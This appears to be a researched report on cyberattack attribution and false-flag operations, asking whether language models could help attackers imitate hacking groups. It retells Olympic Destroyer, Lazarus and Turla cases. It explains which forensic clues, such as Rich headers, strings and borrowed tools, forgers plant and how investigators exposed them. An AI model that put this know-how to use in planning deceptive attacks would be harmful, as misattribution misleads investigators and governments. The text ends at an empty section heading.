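# Language Models and False-Flag Cyberattacks: Can AI Imitate a Hacking Group Well Enough to Mislead Investigators?

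## How investigators decide who was behind a cyberattack

Attribution means deciding who was behind a cyberattack. Governments need an answer before they impose sanctions, bring charges or strike back, and companies use one to prepare for the same attacker's return. Attackers seldom identify themselves, and those who do may lie, so investigators work from what an intruder leaves behind, such as files, server addresses, working habits and the choice of victims. Some attackers plant traces that belong to someone else. When they do this to get a particular other party blamed, the operation is called a false flag. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, could help attackers do this because they can write code and prose in a given style. Whether they can copy a hacking group's habits well enough to mislead investigators depends on which habits investigators rely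 on and how hard each one is to copy.

### From a cluster to a state

Investigators can attribute a cyberattack at three levels. At the lowest level, an analyst notices that several intrusions share a tool, a server or a password and concludes that the same people carried them out. A security company may name this cluster of activity and track it for years as a threat group without identifying any of its members. At the next level, investigators tie the cluster to an organisation, such as a military unit, a criminal gang or a contractor. At the highest level, they decide whether a state ordered the work.

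Investigators can link several attacks to one group and still be unable to name a state behind it. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016), a study from the security company Kaspersky, describes a group known as Wild Neutron that broke into Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter. Analysts could follow the group from one campaign to the next. But its victims ranged from law firms to property companies to Bitcoin businesses, and the researchers who followed it judged that it probably hacked for several paying clients, which left no single state to name.

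Other investigations identify the organisation behind an attack. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, retold how Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike started from an online handle, "cpyy", found in a set of coordinated breaches. Registration data linked the handle to a man named Chen Ping. A folder called "office" in Chen's photo albums held pictures of military hats and buildings, which Hartley used to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan found the case convincing because several independent sources agreed. They also argued that uncertainty normally grows as investigators move from how an intruder got in, which forensic traces can show, to motive and political responsibility, which they have to judge using hypotheses that forensic evidence cannot confirm. States have nonetheless improved at attribution, and Egloff,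 in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that much of the significant activity is now attributed to a named actor.

Even the lowest level of attribution involves judgement. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade pointed out that one company may define a group by a tool and another by a set of phishing servers, so two reports on the "same" group may cover different intrusions. *Wave your false flags!*, Kaspersky's Securelist summary of their study, adds that no company sees everything a group does.

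### The Diamond Model and ATT&CK

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) proposed a standard way to describe an intrusion. It breaks the intrusion into events, each with four parts, which are adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim (quoted in Recorded Future's *Applying Threat Intelligence to the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*). Infrastructure means the servers, domains and accounts that the attacker uses, and capability means the malware and techniques. An investigator usually begins with the victim and a piece of malware. The malware may contain a server address, which may lead to more victims, and the investigator groups the overlapping activity into a cluster. She has to infer the adversary from the other three parts, so a false flag works by planting items borrowed from another group among them to lead her to the wrong adversary.

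MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers behave. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit organisation that maintains it, says it is based on real-world observations. Its entries cover tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is a goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining entry; a technique is a way of reaching that goal; and a procedure is one group's particular way of carrying out the technique. The catalogue also has a profile of each group it tracks. The security company SCYTHE counted 178 threat groups, 59 campaigns and 949 pieces of software in the April 2026 version. The October version added techniques that use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The public profiles help defenders, but they also help anyone who wants to imitate one of the groups. According to Securelist, attackers are keen readers of threat research and learn from it, including from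 what it reports about other groups.

### Which evidence is hardest to forge

*Text strings and timestamps* are the easiest clues to forge, because the attacker has full control of the file and needs nothing from the party he wants to frame. Windows programs normally record their build time, and they often keep folder names, language settings and stray words from the programmer's machine. With enough samples, analysts can reconstruct a group's working day and guess its time zone. American prosecutors who charged five Chinese officers in 2014 described infrastructure that the officers switched off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching office hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan considered both language clues and working hours easy to fake but still worth collecting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) said that metadata is a good clue if the attackers overlooked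 it and did not plant it.

*Shared code and tools* are harder to fake, because the forger has to get hold of them. Source code, the version that programmers write and edit, normally stays with its makers, but compiled copies end up on victims' computers, where others can find and reuse them. Analysts at the security company Symantec concluded that the makers of Duqu, an espionage program, had the source code of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. That is strong evidence of a common origin. The presence of a known tool is much weaker evidence, because groups share tools, developers change employers, and code leaks. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade recount that in November 2012 Turla, a group that researchers widely regard as Russian, realised that a European victim had begun to investigate. The intruders installed a rare piece of Chinese malware called Quarian, removed their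 own program and left. The victim's response team then spent many hours pursuing a Chinese group.

*Servers* are even harder to fake. Attackers reuse them to save money and effort, and some of the records of each server's past use are held by hosting companies, domain registrars and earlier victims, where the attacker can't reach them. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate and claiming to support Islamic State took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. The security company FireEye then found that the website where they published stolen data was in the same block of addresses as known servers of Sofacy, a group that many researchers link to Russian intelligence. To forge such a link, an imitator would need some control over servers that the other group had really used. Borrowing another group's tool is an easier way to create a misleading link, because the tool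 may still contact its old servers, and this limits how far investigators can trust server evidence. Turla's copy of Quarian, for example, contacted servers in Beijing that Turla did not control.

*TTPs* (tactics, techniques and procedures) are hard to forge because they consist of many decisions, spread over weeks, about how to enter, what to look for first, how to move between machines and how carefully to clean up. An imitator has to keep up someone else's habits while still getting his own job done. Rani and Shukla (2025), whose *AURA* system uses language-model agents to match evidence to known groups, explain that researchers have turned to behaviour because fixed clues fail when attackers reuse tools or try to mislead. The ranking of TTPs above servers is open to dispute, since ATT&CK publishes the profiles and many groups share the same techniques. TTPs are therefore hard to forge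 more because of the labour and discipline required than because they are secret. A language model that could work from a written profile would reduce that labour.

*The choice of victims* is harder to fake, as Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade argue, because it reflects real conflicts and interests that outsiders can observe. An attacker who wants a particular ministry's files has to attack that ministry, whoever he pretends to be. He could attack other targets to keep up the pretence, but each one takes time and risks discovery. Analysts can still misread the choice of victims, because some targets interest several countries and mercenary groups like Wild Neutron follow their clients' interests. Prejudice can also lead analysts to conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without evidence,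 that Iran ordered it.

*Non-public sources* are the hardest to forge, because most are created outside the attack and the attacker may not know they exist. They include intercepted calls, informants, and the customer records and logs of email and hosting companies. In the late 1990s, intruders stole data from American defence and research networks in a campaign that investigators named Moonlight Maze. A military task force began with the digital traces, then added intercepts, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, which it checked for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan say these additions made it possible to attribute the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. They call the range of available sources the "aperture", and argue that only states can make it wide enough to attribute the most sophisticated operations.

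Intelligence agencies can rarely make this evidence public. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade compare them to Cassandra, who saw the truth but could not make anyone believe her. Edwards (2017) recalls that when the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, experts doubted the claim until researchers found more evidence and the FBI released some of its own. A forger may therefore care little about deceiving intelligence agencies. Analysts at The Cipher Brief, a publication on security affairs, suggest that the aim may be to weaken public confidence in the accusation and thereby the political will to respond.

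### Imitation and hiding

An attacker can hide its own role in an attack, or it can imitate another party so that the attack looks like that party's work. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the same article, reserved the term "false flag" for posing as an actor who really exists, because any retaliation would then fall on that actor. Others use the term more broadly. An interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017) also applies it to inventing a hacktivist group that claims the attack. An invented group can shield the attacker, but it leaves the victim with no real group to punish.

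False clues can hide an attacker even when they contradict one another, because they only need to confuse investigators. For example, phone malware from Cloud Atlas, a group that researchers think probably spoke Russian, contained Arabic text in one version and Hindi characters in another. The group's operators connected through hijacked home routers, mostly in South Korea.

Imitators must know the other group's habits, reproduce them consistently in several kinds of evidence, and remove traces of their own. Investigators may also hold unpublished facts about the group being copied, and a single mismatch can expose the imitation. The makers of Duqu 2.0, the successor to the program described above, put the phrase "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of one of the Chinese officers charged in 2014, into one component. Kaspersky's researchers dismissed the hint because the Chinese group would have needed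 Duqu's source code. In attacks on Peruvian institutions in 2015, a group named TigerMilk signed its malware with the stolen certificate that Stuxnet had used. The certificate had expired years before and no longer helped the malware past any defence, so the researchers concluded that its only plausible use was to mislead.

Specialists caught these attempts, and a list like this does not include forgeries that succeeded. Kaspersky's researchers thought the Duqu hint might still have misled a response team that only searched the web for odd strings. In 2018 the makers of the malware that struck the Winter Olympics went further and forged a technical fingerprint of Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea.

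### How much one clue is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say what forgery does to a clue. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule for using it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before looking at the malware, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that group A carried out an attack, based on the victim and the political situation. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. She then finds an indicator (a trace such as a file or a text string) that appears in 60% of A's attacks and 1% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 1% = 60. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 60 = 15, which is a probability of 15/16, or about 94%.

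Now suppose that other attackers begin to copy the indicator, and it turns up in 20% of their attacks, while Group A's behavior stays the same. The ratio falls to 60 ÷ 20 = 3, the posterior odds to 0.75, and the probability to about 43%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 comparable attacks, A carries out 200 and leaves the indicator in 120. The indicator appears in 8 of the other 800 attacks before the copying starts and in 160 afterwards. A's share of the attacks with the indicator therefore drops from 120 in 128 to 120 in 280.

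These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a clue's value depends mainly on how rare it is among other attackers. If a clue is easy to forge, it can become much weaker evidence even if most attackers never try to imitate it. If the share of other attackers who show the clue rose from 1% to 5%, the ratio would fall from 60 to 12 and the probability would fall to 75%.

A second such indicator helps less than it seems to, because a forger who plants one will probably plant the other. If the two occurred independently, their ratios would multiply to 3,600, and the investigator could be almost certain that A was responsible. If instead both appear together in 1% of other groups' attacks and 36% of A's (60% of 60%), the ratio for the pair is 36 and the probability is 90%. Evidence from a separate source, such as a hosting company's records, is more useful than another string from the same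 file.

Real investigators seldom know any of these percentages. They build a group's profile from attacks they have already attributed to it, partly because of the same indicators, so the 60% may be inflated. Rid and Buchanan distrust formal models in this field and warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". They argue that no routine can calculate attribution, and advise investigators to state their conclusions in the graded language of intelligence estimates and to be open about the limits of their knowledge.

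## Olympic Destroyer, 2018: a forged North Korean fingerprint

On 9 February 2018 the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and malware began shutting down computers that supported the Games. Its makers had planted clues that pointed to Lazarus, the North Korean group, and one of them at first looked conclusive. Security companies, American prosecutors and the British government have published findings on the attack. Together, these give an unusually full account of how human forgers imitated another group and how investigators caught them.

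### The attack on the opening ceremony

Display monitors went dark and the Wi-Fi failed, which hampered reporters at the ceremony. The Olympic website went offline, and some seats stayed empty because spectators could not print their tickets. Officials restored the systems in about 12 hours, according to Mercer and Rascagneres, two researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat research team.

The attack also hit businesses around the Games. Kaspersky's researchers gained access to a server at a hotel in a nearby ski resort that was not an official venue. The malware had stopped the resort's ski lifts and gates. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* explains that the attackers had released it from the server that ran the lifts, so the stoppage was deliberate. The researchers concluded that the attackers had also breached a second resort hotel, a company that made automation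 software for ski resorts, the French IT provider Atos and the Games' own network.

Talos named the malware Olympic Destroyer. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. On each machine it collected passwords from web browsers and Windows, then added them to its next copy, which used them to log in to other machines. Mercer and Rascagneres found 44 accounts inside one sample. Another component, the wiper, overwrote files on shared network drives for an hour. It then deleted backups and logs, disabled Windows services and left the computer unable to start normally.

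The attackers had administrator accounts and could have done far more damage, yet they left the files on each computer's own drive intact. Kaspersky's researchers could only guess why. They suggested a show of strength, a cautious test of a weapon, or an experiment to see how investigators would respond to false clues.

### Suspects in three countries

Security companies keep large collections of malware and search new samples for code that has appeared before. Within a week of the attack, these comparisons had pointed to suspects in three countries.

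Mercer and Rascagneres, who published the first analysis on 12 February, named no culprit but noted that some of the techniques had appeared in NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive programs from 2017. The British government blamed NotPetya on Russian military intelligence in February 2018. Also on 12 February, the Israeli company Intezer, which specialises in finding reused code, announced a link to China. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Warn Against Knee-Jerk Attribution of 'Olympic Destroyer' Attack* quoted Intezer's finding that many small fragments of code were "uniquely linked" to APT3, APT10 and APT12, three groups that researchers regard as Chinese. The New York Times reported clues leading to Fancy Bear, another name for the Russian group Sofacy. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, described slight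 but consistent similarities to several families of Lazarus malware.

Microsoft gave another clue pointing to Russia when it announced that the malware used EternalRomance, a leaked American hacking tool that BadRabbit had also used. It withdrew the claim a couple of days later, but SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware* still repeated it as fact in March.

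On 26 February Talos reviewed the clues one by one, and most turned out to be weak. The Chinese link rested partly on an 18.5% overlap between Olympic Destroyer and a password-stealing tool that APT3 had used. But that tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download for free, so the overlap may show only that two sets of programmers started from the same public code. Intezer's other finding was harder to dismiss, because it concerned a function for generating encryption keys that had previously appeared only in APT10's malware. Talos left open the possibility that its author had made a mistake.

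Two clues pointed to North Korea. The malware looked for a file whose name resembled file names in the malware Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus, used to steal from a bank in Bangladesh in 2016. The wiper also handled large files in the same unusual way as Bluenoroff's wiper. Talos considered the second clue stronger, but researchers had already published both the file names and the wiping routine, so another attacker could have copied them.

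The Russian clues had the same weakness. Kaspersky found that parts of the code resembled NotPetya's in function but worked differently, using commands that security blogs had discussed publicly. Talos also found that the malware loaded, but never used, data structures from a published demonstration of EternalBlue, another leaked exploit. These may have been planted to mislead analysts or left over from an abandoned feature.

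Recorded Future's analysts blamed the confusion on how investigators compared code. A computer can measure exactly how much code two files share, but the measurement does not show why they share it. If an analyst treats one or two matching functions as significant, almost any suspected group will match. The analysts also suggested that the attackers might have mixed the clues on purpose to confuse researchers. The strongest clue in the malware, however, matched only one group.

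### The Rich header

When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's tools, a component called the linker joins the separate pieces into one file. Near the start of that file, it also records which tools made the pieces. Microsoft has never documented this record, which researchers call the Rich header after the word "Rich" that marks its end. Each entry identifies a tool, its build number and the number of pieces it produced. For example, a program written as three C++ files gets an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three. The record doesn't affect how the program runs, and many programmers don't know it exists.

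Two files with the same Rich header probably come from the same project, or at least from similar projects on similar machines. On 13 February, Kaspersky's researchers found that the Olympic Destroyer wiper's header was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware. No other file in the company's collection, malicious or harmless, had the same header.

Kaspersky's own accounts of what happened next differ. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), a Kaspersky press release, says that the match, together with other similarities, led the company's researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. Securelist's *The devil’s in the Rich header*, published at about the same time, says that the match seemed too good to be true and felt like a false flag from the start. Both may be accurate if members of the team disagreed. Either way, the company held back from accusing Lazarus in public.

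Several things about the attack did not fit Lazarus. Kim Jong-un's sister was a guest at the opening ceremony, which made it an odd target for North Korea. Olympic Destroyer also locked some of its components with a password, as Lazarus did, but Lazarus used passwords of more than 30 characters and kept them out of the malware. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the worm carried it along because it had to spread without an operator. A password stored in the malware gives hardly any protection, and the researchers thought it unlikely that Lazarus would work this way.

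The researchers therefore checked the header against the program around it. According to the header, the wiper was a small program made with Visual Studio 6, a version of Microsoft's programming software from 1998, plus a few newer library parts. That description fitted the Bluenoroff file perfectly. But the Olympic wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its opening instructions were of a kind that only the 2010 version generates. An authentic header would have listed the 2010 tools, but this one listed none and counted Visual Studio 6 pieces that the file did not contain. The researchers also used the 2010 version to build an almost identical program, and its header looked completely different. They concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from Bluenoroff's malware.

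A second sample strengthened the conclusion. On the day of the attack, someone in France uploaded another version of the wiper to a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. This version lacked the one-hour delay, and its Rich header appeared genuine. Its timestamp was 10:42:19 GMT, well over an hour after the attack on the hotels began. The researchers inferred that the attackers, in a hurry to cause visible damage before the ceremony started, had built a new version and forgotten to fake its header. If Lazarus's programmers had made both versions on their usual machines, it would be hard to explain why only one had the Bluenoroff header.

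Timestamps are easy to forge, so the researchers' account of a rushed rebuild needs other evidence. American prosecutors later said the wiper was launched in one IT supplier's network at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time (10:42 GMT). That match supports the researchers' account, unless prosecutors took the time from the file itself. They did not explain where they got it.

A perfect match could mislead because an attacker outside Lazarus might copy the header on purpose. Kaspersky's search established only that the header almost never turns up in unrelated programs by chance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of Lazarus's wipers carry the header and that one in 100 attackers of other origins would plant it. The likelihood ratio is then 30% ÷ 1% = 30, however many millions of innocent files the company has searched. If the politics of the ceremony make Lazarus an unlikely culprit, with a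 prior probability of 5%, the match raises that probability to only about 61%. The researchers were therefore right to keep weighing motive and habits after finding an exact match.

Once the researchers knew the header had been copied, they had evidence against Lazarus's involvement, since a group has little reason to forge its own fingerprint. Lazarus could in theory have done so as a double bluff, hoping that investigators would expose the forgery and clear the group. Kaspersky's researchers rejected this explanation because the attackers could not know how skilled the investigators would be, and because Lazarus had no evident motive. Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov said in Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018) that he was completely confident that Lazarus was innocent.

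The researchers were much less sure who had carried out the attack. They traced a server in Argentina, which the attackers had used to control infected machines, to a reseller in Bulgaria. The buyer had connected through NordVPN, which hides a customer's internet address. Other registration details led the researchers to Sweden and then to a small network in Kazakhstan, but they could trace them no further. Sofacy had also used NordVPN and the same hosting company, but both sell to anyone with bitcoin. Vitaly Kamluk, who led the team, said the team had not attributed the attack to Sofacy. SecurityWeek raised the possibility that Russian hackers were retaliating against Lazarus for an earlier attempt to blame them for its own attacks.

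### The indictment and the British statement

In late February 2018, anonymous American officials blamed the attack on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* (2018). They said its hackers had had access to as many as 300 computers connected with the Games and had used North Korean internet addresses as a disguise. The officials produced no public evidence, and Kaspersky's researchers complained that such stories only spread rumours.

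On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), prosecutors accused them of attacks including NotPetya, blackouts in Ukraine and Olympic Destroyer, and named two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, as developers of parts of the Olympic malware. According to the prosecutors, the officers spent time in the months before the Olympic attack studying samples of Lazarus's malware, its system tools and its wipers to imitate them.

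The prosecutors saw the attack as revenge for the International Olympic Committee's decision on 5 December 2017 to bar Russia from competing under its own flag because of state-sponsored doping. By their own chronology, the officers began preparing phishing emails about the Games in early November, a month before the ban, which complicates this motive a little. But investigations of the doping had been under way for years by then and had already kept 111 Russian athletes out of the 2016 Summer Games. The prosecutors wrote that by 21 December the officers were inside the network of an IT company that supported the Games, and that in January they took login details from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers.

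Much of what the prosecutors described could not have come from the malware. They knew which officer had drafted which email and on what day, which accounts the unit had opened under false names, and which websites it had researched. They also alleged that, shortly after launching the attack, members of the unit logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of it.

The indictment does not disclose how investigators learned these things. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) thanks Google, Facebook, Twitter, Cisco, several foreign governments and the British intelligence services, and some of the information may have come from them. Several of the phishing emails came from Gmail accounts, and Google could have seen records of those accounts that no forensic analyst could recover from a victim's computer. This is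 an inference, and American or allied intelligence may have supplied just as much.

In early 2018, CrowdStrike's *Malicious Spear-Phishing Campaign Targets Upcoming Winter Olympics in South Korea* (2018) described emails that pretended to come from South Korea's National Counter-Terrorism Center and used a newly released tool for concealing data in images. Kaspersky's researchers connected these emails to Olympic Destroyer because a script in them closely resembled a backdoor on a victim's network. The companies did not know who had sent the emails, but prosecutors later alleged that Anatoliy Kovalev, one of the six officers, wrote and sent such an email on 28 December 2017, eight days after the concealment tool was released.

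Britain made its own accusation on 19 October 2020, the day the American charges became public. In *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), the UK government said that the GRU unit had tried to pass itself off as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. The National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cyber defence agency, judged with high confidence that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible for the attack and the others listed. It based such assessments on all kinds of sources, including secret ones, and released none of the underlying evidence.

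The British government accused the unit of posing as Chinese hackers as well as North Korean ones, while American prosecutors named only Lazarus as the group whose malware the officers imitated in this attack. The fragments that Intezer found may have been deliberate if the unit also meant to implicate China, or they may be leftovers of shared code like Mimikatz if it did not. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which. The two accusations also aren't independent, because the Americans had help from British intelligence and both governments probably relied on some of the same material.

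The charges remain accusations, as the Justice Department said. The defendants lived in Russia, where an American court could not easily reach them, and Moscow has repeatedly denied involvement, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*. Even so, the public case is strong, with a motive, a link between the phishing and the worm, and a detailed account of individual officers' actions. The attackers' later targets are also consistent with Russian involvement. Kaspersky found the same group active again in 2018 against European organisations that protect against chemical and biological threats. Prosecutors accused Unit 74455 of targeting the international chemical weapons watchdog and a British defence laboratory that April, after the poisoning of the former GRU officer Sergei Skripal. MITRE ATT&CK's *Olympic Destroyer* (2019)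 now lists the malware as Sandworm's.

### How well the forgery worked

The forgers "fooled a lot of smart people," Kamluk told Dark Reading. They planted clues at several depths, from a familiar file name that a quick search would turn up to a header that only a specialist would examine. Kamluk said that, to his team's knowledge, nobody had used that header evidence for attribution before, so the forgers had bet that someone would find it. They also left the malware easy to find, although it contained a wiper that could have erased its own components. Kamluk thought they wanted investigators to find it and blame Lazarus.

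The forgers were less successful at making the clues agree with one another. The header belonged to a different program, and the second sample lacked the disguise. The malware also handled passwords differently from Lazarus's, because the forgers had to build a worm that spread by itself.

According to prosecutors, the attackers spent months preparing the imitation and studied another group's malware samples. Language models could shorten that kind of work, but even a more consistent forgery would not have altered the account records, server logs and intelligence that the indictment appears to rely on. Exposing the forged header cleared Lazarus but did not lead anyone to Unit 74455.

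The doubt lasted longer for the public than for investigators. Kaspersky's researchers found the match four days after the attack and published their refutation within a month, on 8 March. American officials were privately blaming the GRU before then. The public waited two years and eight months for an official accusation with names and dates. During that time, as Talos had warned, a government could cite the security companies' mistaken attributions to support a denial.

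The forgery probably explains only part of that delay. Going by the dates in the same British statement, the UK took about four months to blame Unit 74455 for the 2019 attack on Georgian websites, eight months for NotPetya, and more than four years for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. The Olympic accusation falls well within this range. Governments consider diplomacy and law as well as evidence when deciding when to accuse.

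## Planted Russian words and borrowed Iranian tools

Lazarus, the group that the Olympic forgers imitated in 2018, had itself begun planting false clues in 2016 by adding Russian words to its malware. In the same period, the Russian group Turla spied on victims through tools and servers it had taken over from Iranian hackers. Neither method involved a forged header like the one in Olympic Destroyer.

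### Russian words in North Korean malware

In early 2017 several Polish banks discovered malware on their computers. Their staff had picked it up from the website of Poland's financial regulator, which the attackers had altered so that it infected selected visitors. Symantec found that the same campaign had targeted more than 100 organisations in 31 countries. SC Magazine reported an early, tentative link to a Russian criminal gang.

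In *Lazarus' False Flag Malware*, Shevchenko and Nish, two analysts at the British company BAE Systems, described half a dozen samples of the malware they had taken apart. The program used six Russian words, spelled in Latin letters, to name its commands and the stages of its connection to the attackers' server. Paganini (2017), in *Experts at BAE Systems found false flags in the Lazarus malware*, reproduced their list, in which five of the six words contain mistakes.

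All five words lack the soft sign, a letter that usually ends Russian infinitives and that careful writers of Latin-letter Russian show with an apostrophe. Without it, "poluchit", which the author presumably meant as "to receive", reads as "he will receive". In two of the words the author also chose the wrong form of the verb. Most Russian verbs come in pairs, one for an action in progress and one for a completed action, and the analysts thought that a Russian would have used the completed form. SecurityWeek's *Russian Words Used as Decoy in Lazarus-Linked Bank Attacks* reported that some words followed the pronunciation guides that online translators display. Shevchenko and Nish concluded that the author had probably typed the commands into such a translator.

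Russians who type their language in Latin letters often drop the soft sign, so that error alone would prove little. The wrong verb forms are stronger evidence. *Lazarus Arisen*, a report by Group-IB, a security company founded in Moscow, points to a further mistake, which is less clear. It found that "poluchit" labelled a command that made the infected computer send data, whereas BAE's analysts described the same word as marking the receipt of data. The two accounts may describe the same exchange from different sides, since the attackers' server receives whatever the infected computer sends.

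The mistakes showed that the author was probably not a native speaker, but they could not identify the author, because a Chinese or Brazilian programmer using the same translator might have made them too. The reason to think Lazarus planted the Russian words is that they had no obvious practical use. According to Group-IB, they appeared in a new version of a tool that Lazarus already used, and another Lazarus program from the same set had ordinary English commands.

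Other Russian clues in the attack were authentic. Lazarus broke into browsers with exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for Adobe Flash and Microsoft Silverlight, and these contained Russian slang, including a word for a clueless beginner. Group-IB found that Lazarus had borrowed them from kits made by Russian-speaking criminals. The attackers also protected their files with Enigma, a commercial product by a Russian developer. CyberScoop's *North Korean hackers wanted investigators to think Russians hacked banks* treated the slang as further evidence of poor Russian. But Kaspersky's *Lazarus Under the Hood* criticized only the Russian in the backdoor, the program that gave the attackers remote control, calling it "a very cheap imitation". Lazarus's Russian clues were thus convincing only when it reused what Russian speakers had written.

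But borrowed tools are weaker evidence of intent to mislead. An attacker might choose Enigma because it works, as CyberScoop noted, and might use a criminal exploit to save time. Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition InfoSec, told CyberScoop he guessed the Russian words were intentional but said the reason was "anyone's guess". He added that the North Koreans had repeatedly blamed hacktivists for their destructive attacks.

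Group-IB reported that the disguise misled some researchers who had analyzed the code only quickly. By late February 2017, a few weeks after the story broke in Poland, BAE's analysts had exposed it. Lazarus had also reused its own malware. Kaspersky's researchers found that the backdoor in the European attacks was the same one the group had used against a bank in South East Asia the year before, with a protective wrapping added. Its code and its way of communicating matched an older family of Lazarus malware.

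Evidence from servers then tied the operators to North Korea. Kaspersky's blog post *Lazarus Under The Hood* described a server in Europe that the attackers had used to control infected computers. The operator normally connected through intermediaries in several countries, but the server's log recorded one short connection from a North Korean range of IP addresses. The operator had also installed cryptocurrency-mining software, which used so much computing power that the server froze. Kaspersky's researchers thought the freeze might explain why nobody had wiped the log.

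Group-IB followed the attackers through three layers of hijacked servers and found operators connecting to the innermost layer from two addresses that it identified as North Korean. One belonged to a North Korean internet provider and was in the same block as two addresses shown in a 2016 South Korean television report about an earlier attack. The other address's link to North Korea was less certain, because it belonged to a Chinese network and only some sources assigned its range to North Korea. Kaspersky's researchers called North Korea a key part of the puzzle but did not say that it was behind every attack by Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus.

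### Turla and the Iranian tools

In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about two spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus, which it had seen Turla use alongside its own malware, Snake. In October 2019, the NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) and a parallel version from the American National Security Agency (NSA), *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019), reported that both programs were very likely Iranian. Until then, the borrowed tools could have led investigators to blame Iran for a Turla break-in. An analyst who found Neuron and had read only the first warnings might also have blamed Turla for an Iranian one.

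Turla had placed its own malware on computers that the Iranian group used to run its operations and copied files from them. These included recordings of the Iranian operators' keystrokes, lists of their current victims, passwords for their servers, and the code needed to build new copies of Neuron that would work without any Iranian server. The agencies judged that the people behind Neuron and Nautilus were almost certainly unaware of this. They did not name the Iranian group. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), an American government alert, relied on Symantec to identify it as APT34, which researchers also call OilRig.

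The agencies uncovered the takeover by comparing victims. As they and other researchers found more computers with Neuron or Nautilus, they saw a large cluster in the Middle East, in military establishments, government departments, scientific organisations and universities. Only some of these computers also had Snake. Connection records showed that servers linked to Turla had controlled some of the implants, while rented servers that researchers associated with Iranian groups had contacted others. In some cases the implant was installed from an Iranian address and later used from a Turla address.

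The agencies rejected collaboration between the two groups as an explanation for that sequence because of how Turla searched for victims. The Iranian group had left web shells, small hidden scripts that let an intruder run commands, on servers around the world. Turla scanned the internet for them from computers it had already infected with Snake. Investigators recovered a log of these scans from one such computer, and it listed more than 3,500 addresses. A partner could have asked the Iranians for the locations. Turla had the cryptographic keys to operate the web shells, but the agencies inferred that it did not know where all the shells were.

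Turla looked for Iranian web shells and tried to use them in at least 35 countries, but it did not get in everywhere it tried. Coda Story reported successful break-ins in at least 20 countries. Turla also logged in to the Iranian group's control panels for a tool called Poison Frog and used them to order infected computers to download Turla's own malware. Symantec had described one such victim in the Middle East four months before the advisory.

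The published evidence suggests that blame falling on Iran was more likely a by-product of Turla's operation than its purpose, although Coda Story called the operation a false flag that made Iran look responsible. The agencies wrote that Turla was pursuing its own intelligence needs, and the title of their advisory gives the aim as reaching more victims. Turla connected to the Iranian control panels from its own servers, which would be careless if it wanted to frame Iran. It also concentrated on the Middle East, where both groups wanted information, and used the Iranian web shells to get in before installing other tools.

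Access alone doesn't easily explain some of what Turla did. It installed Neuron on computers it could already reach through Snake, which the agencies described as a test, and later on new victims' computers. Using Neuron on new victims would have hidden Turla's own tools and directed some suspicion at Iran, and Turla may have welcomed both effects. It remains unproven that Turla used the Iranian tools as a false flag. Its use of the Chinese program Quarian in 2012 is much easier to read as deliberate deception.

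The public cases may be a small share of all false-flag operations. Alexander Klimburg of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies told Coda Story that intelligence agencies seldom unmask such operations, because doing so reveals how much they can see. Neuron's code really was Iranian, so nothing in it could have exposed Turla. Investigators relied on connection records and a log from a victim's computer, which an analyst with only the malware would not have had.

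### CyberCaliphate and TV5Monde

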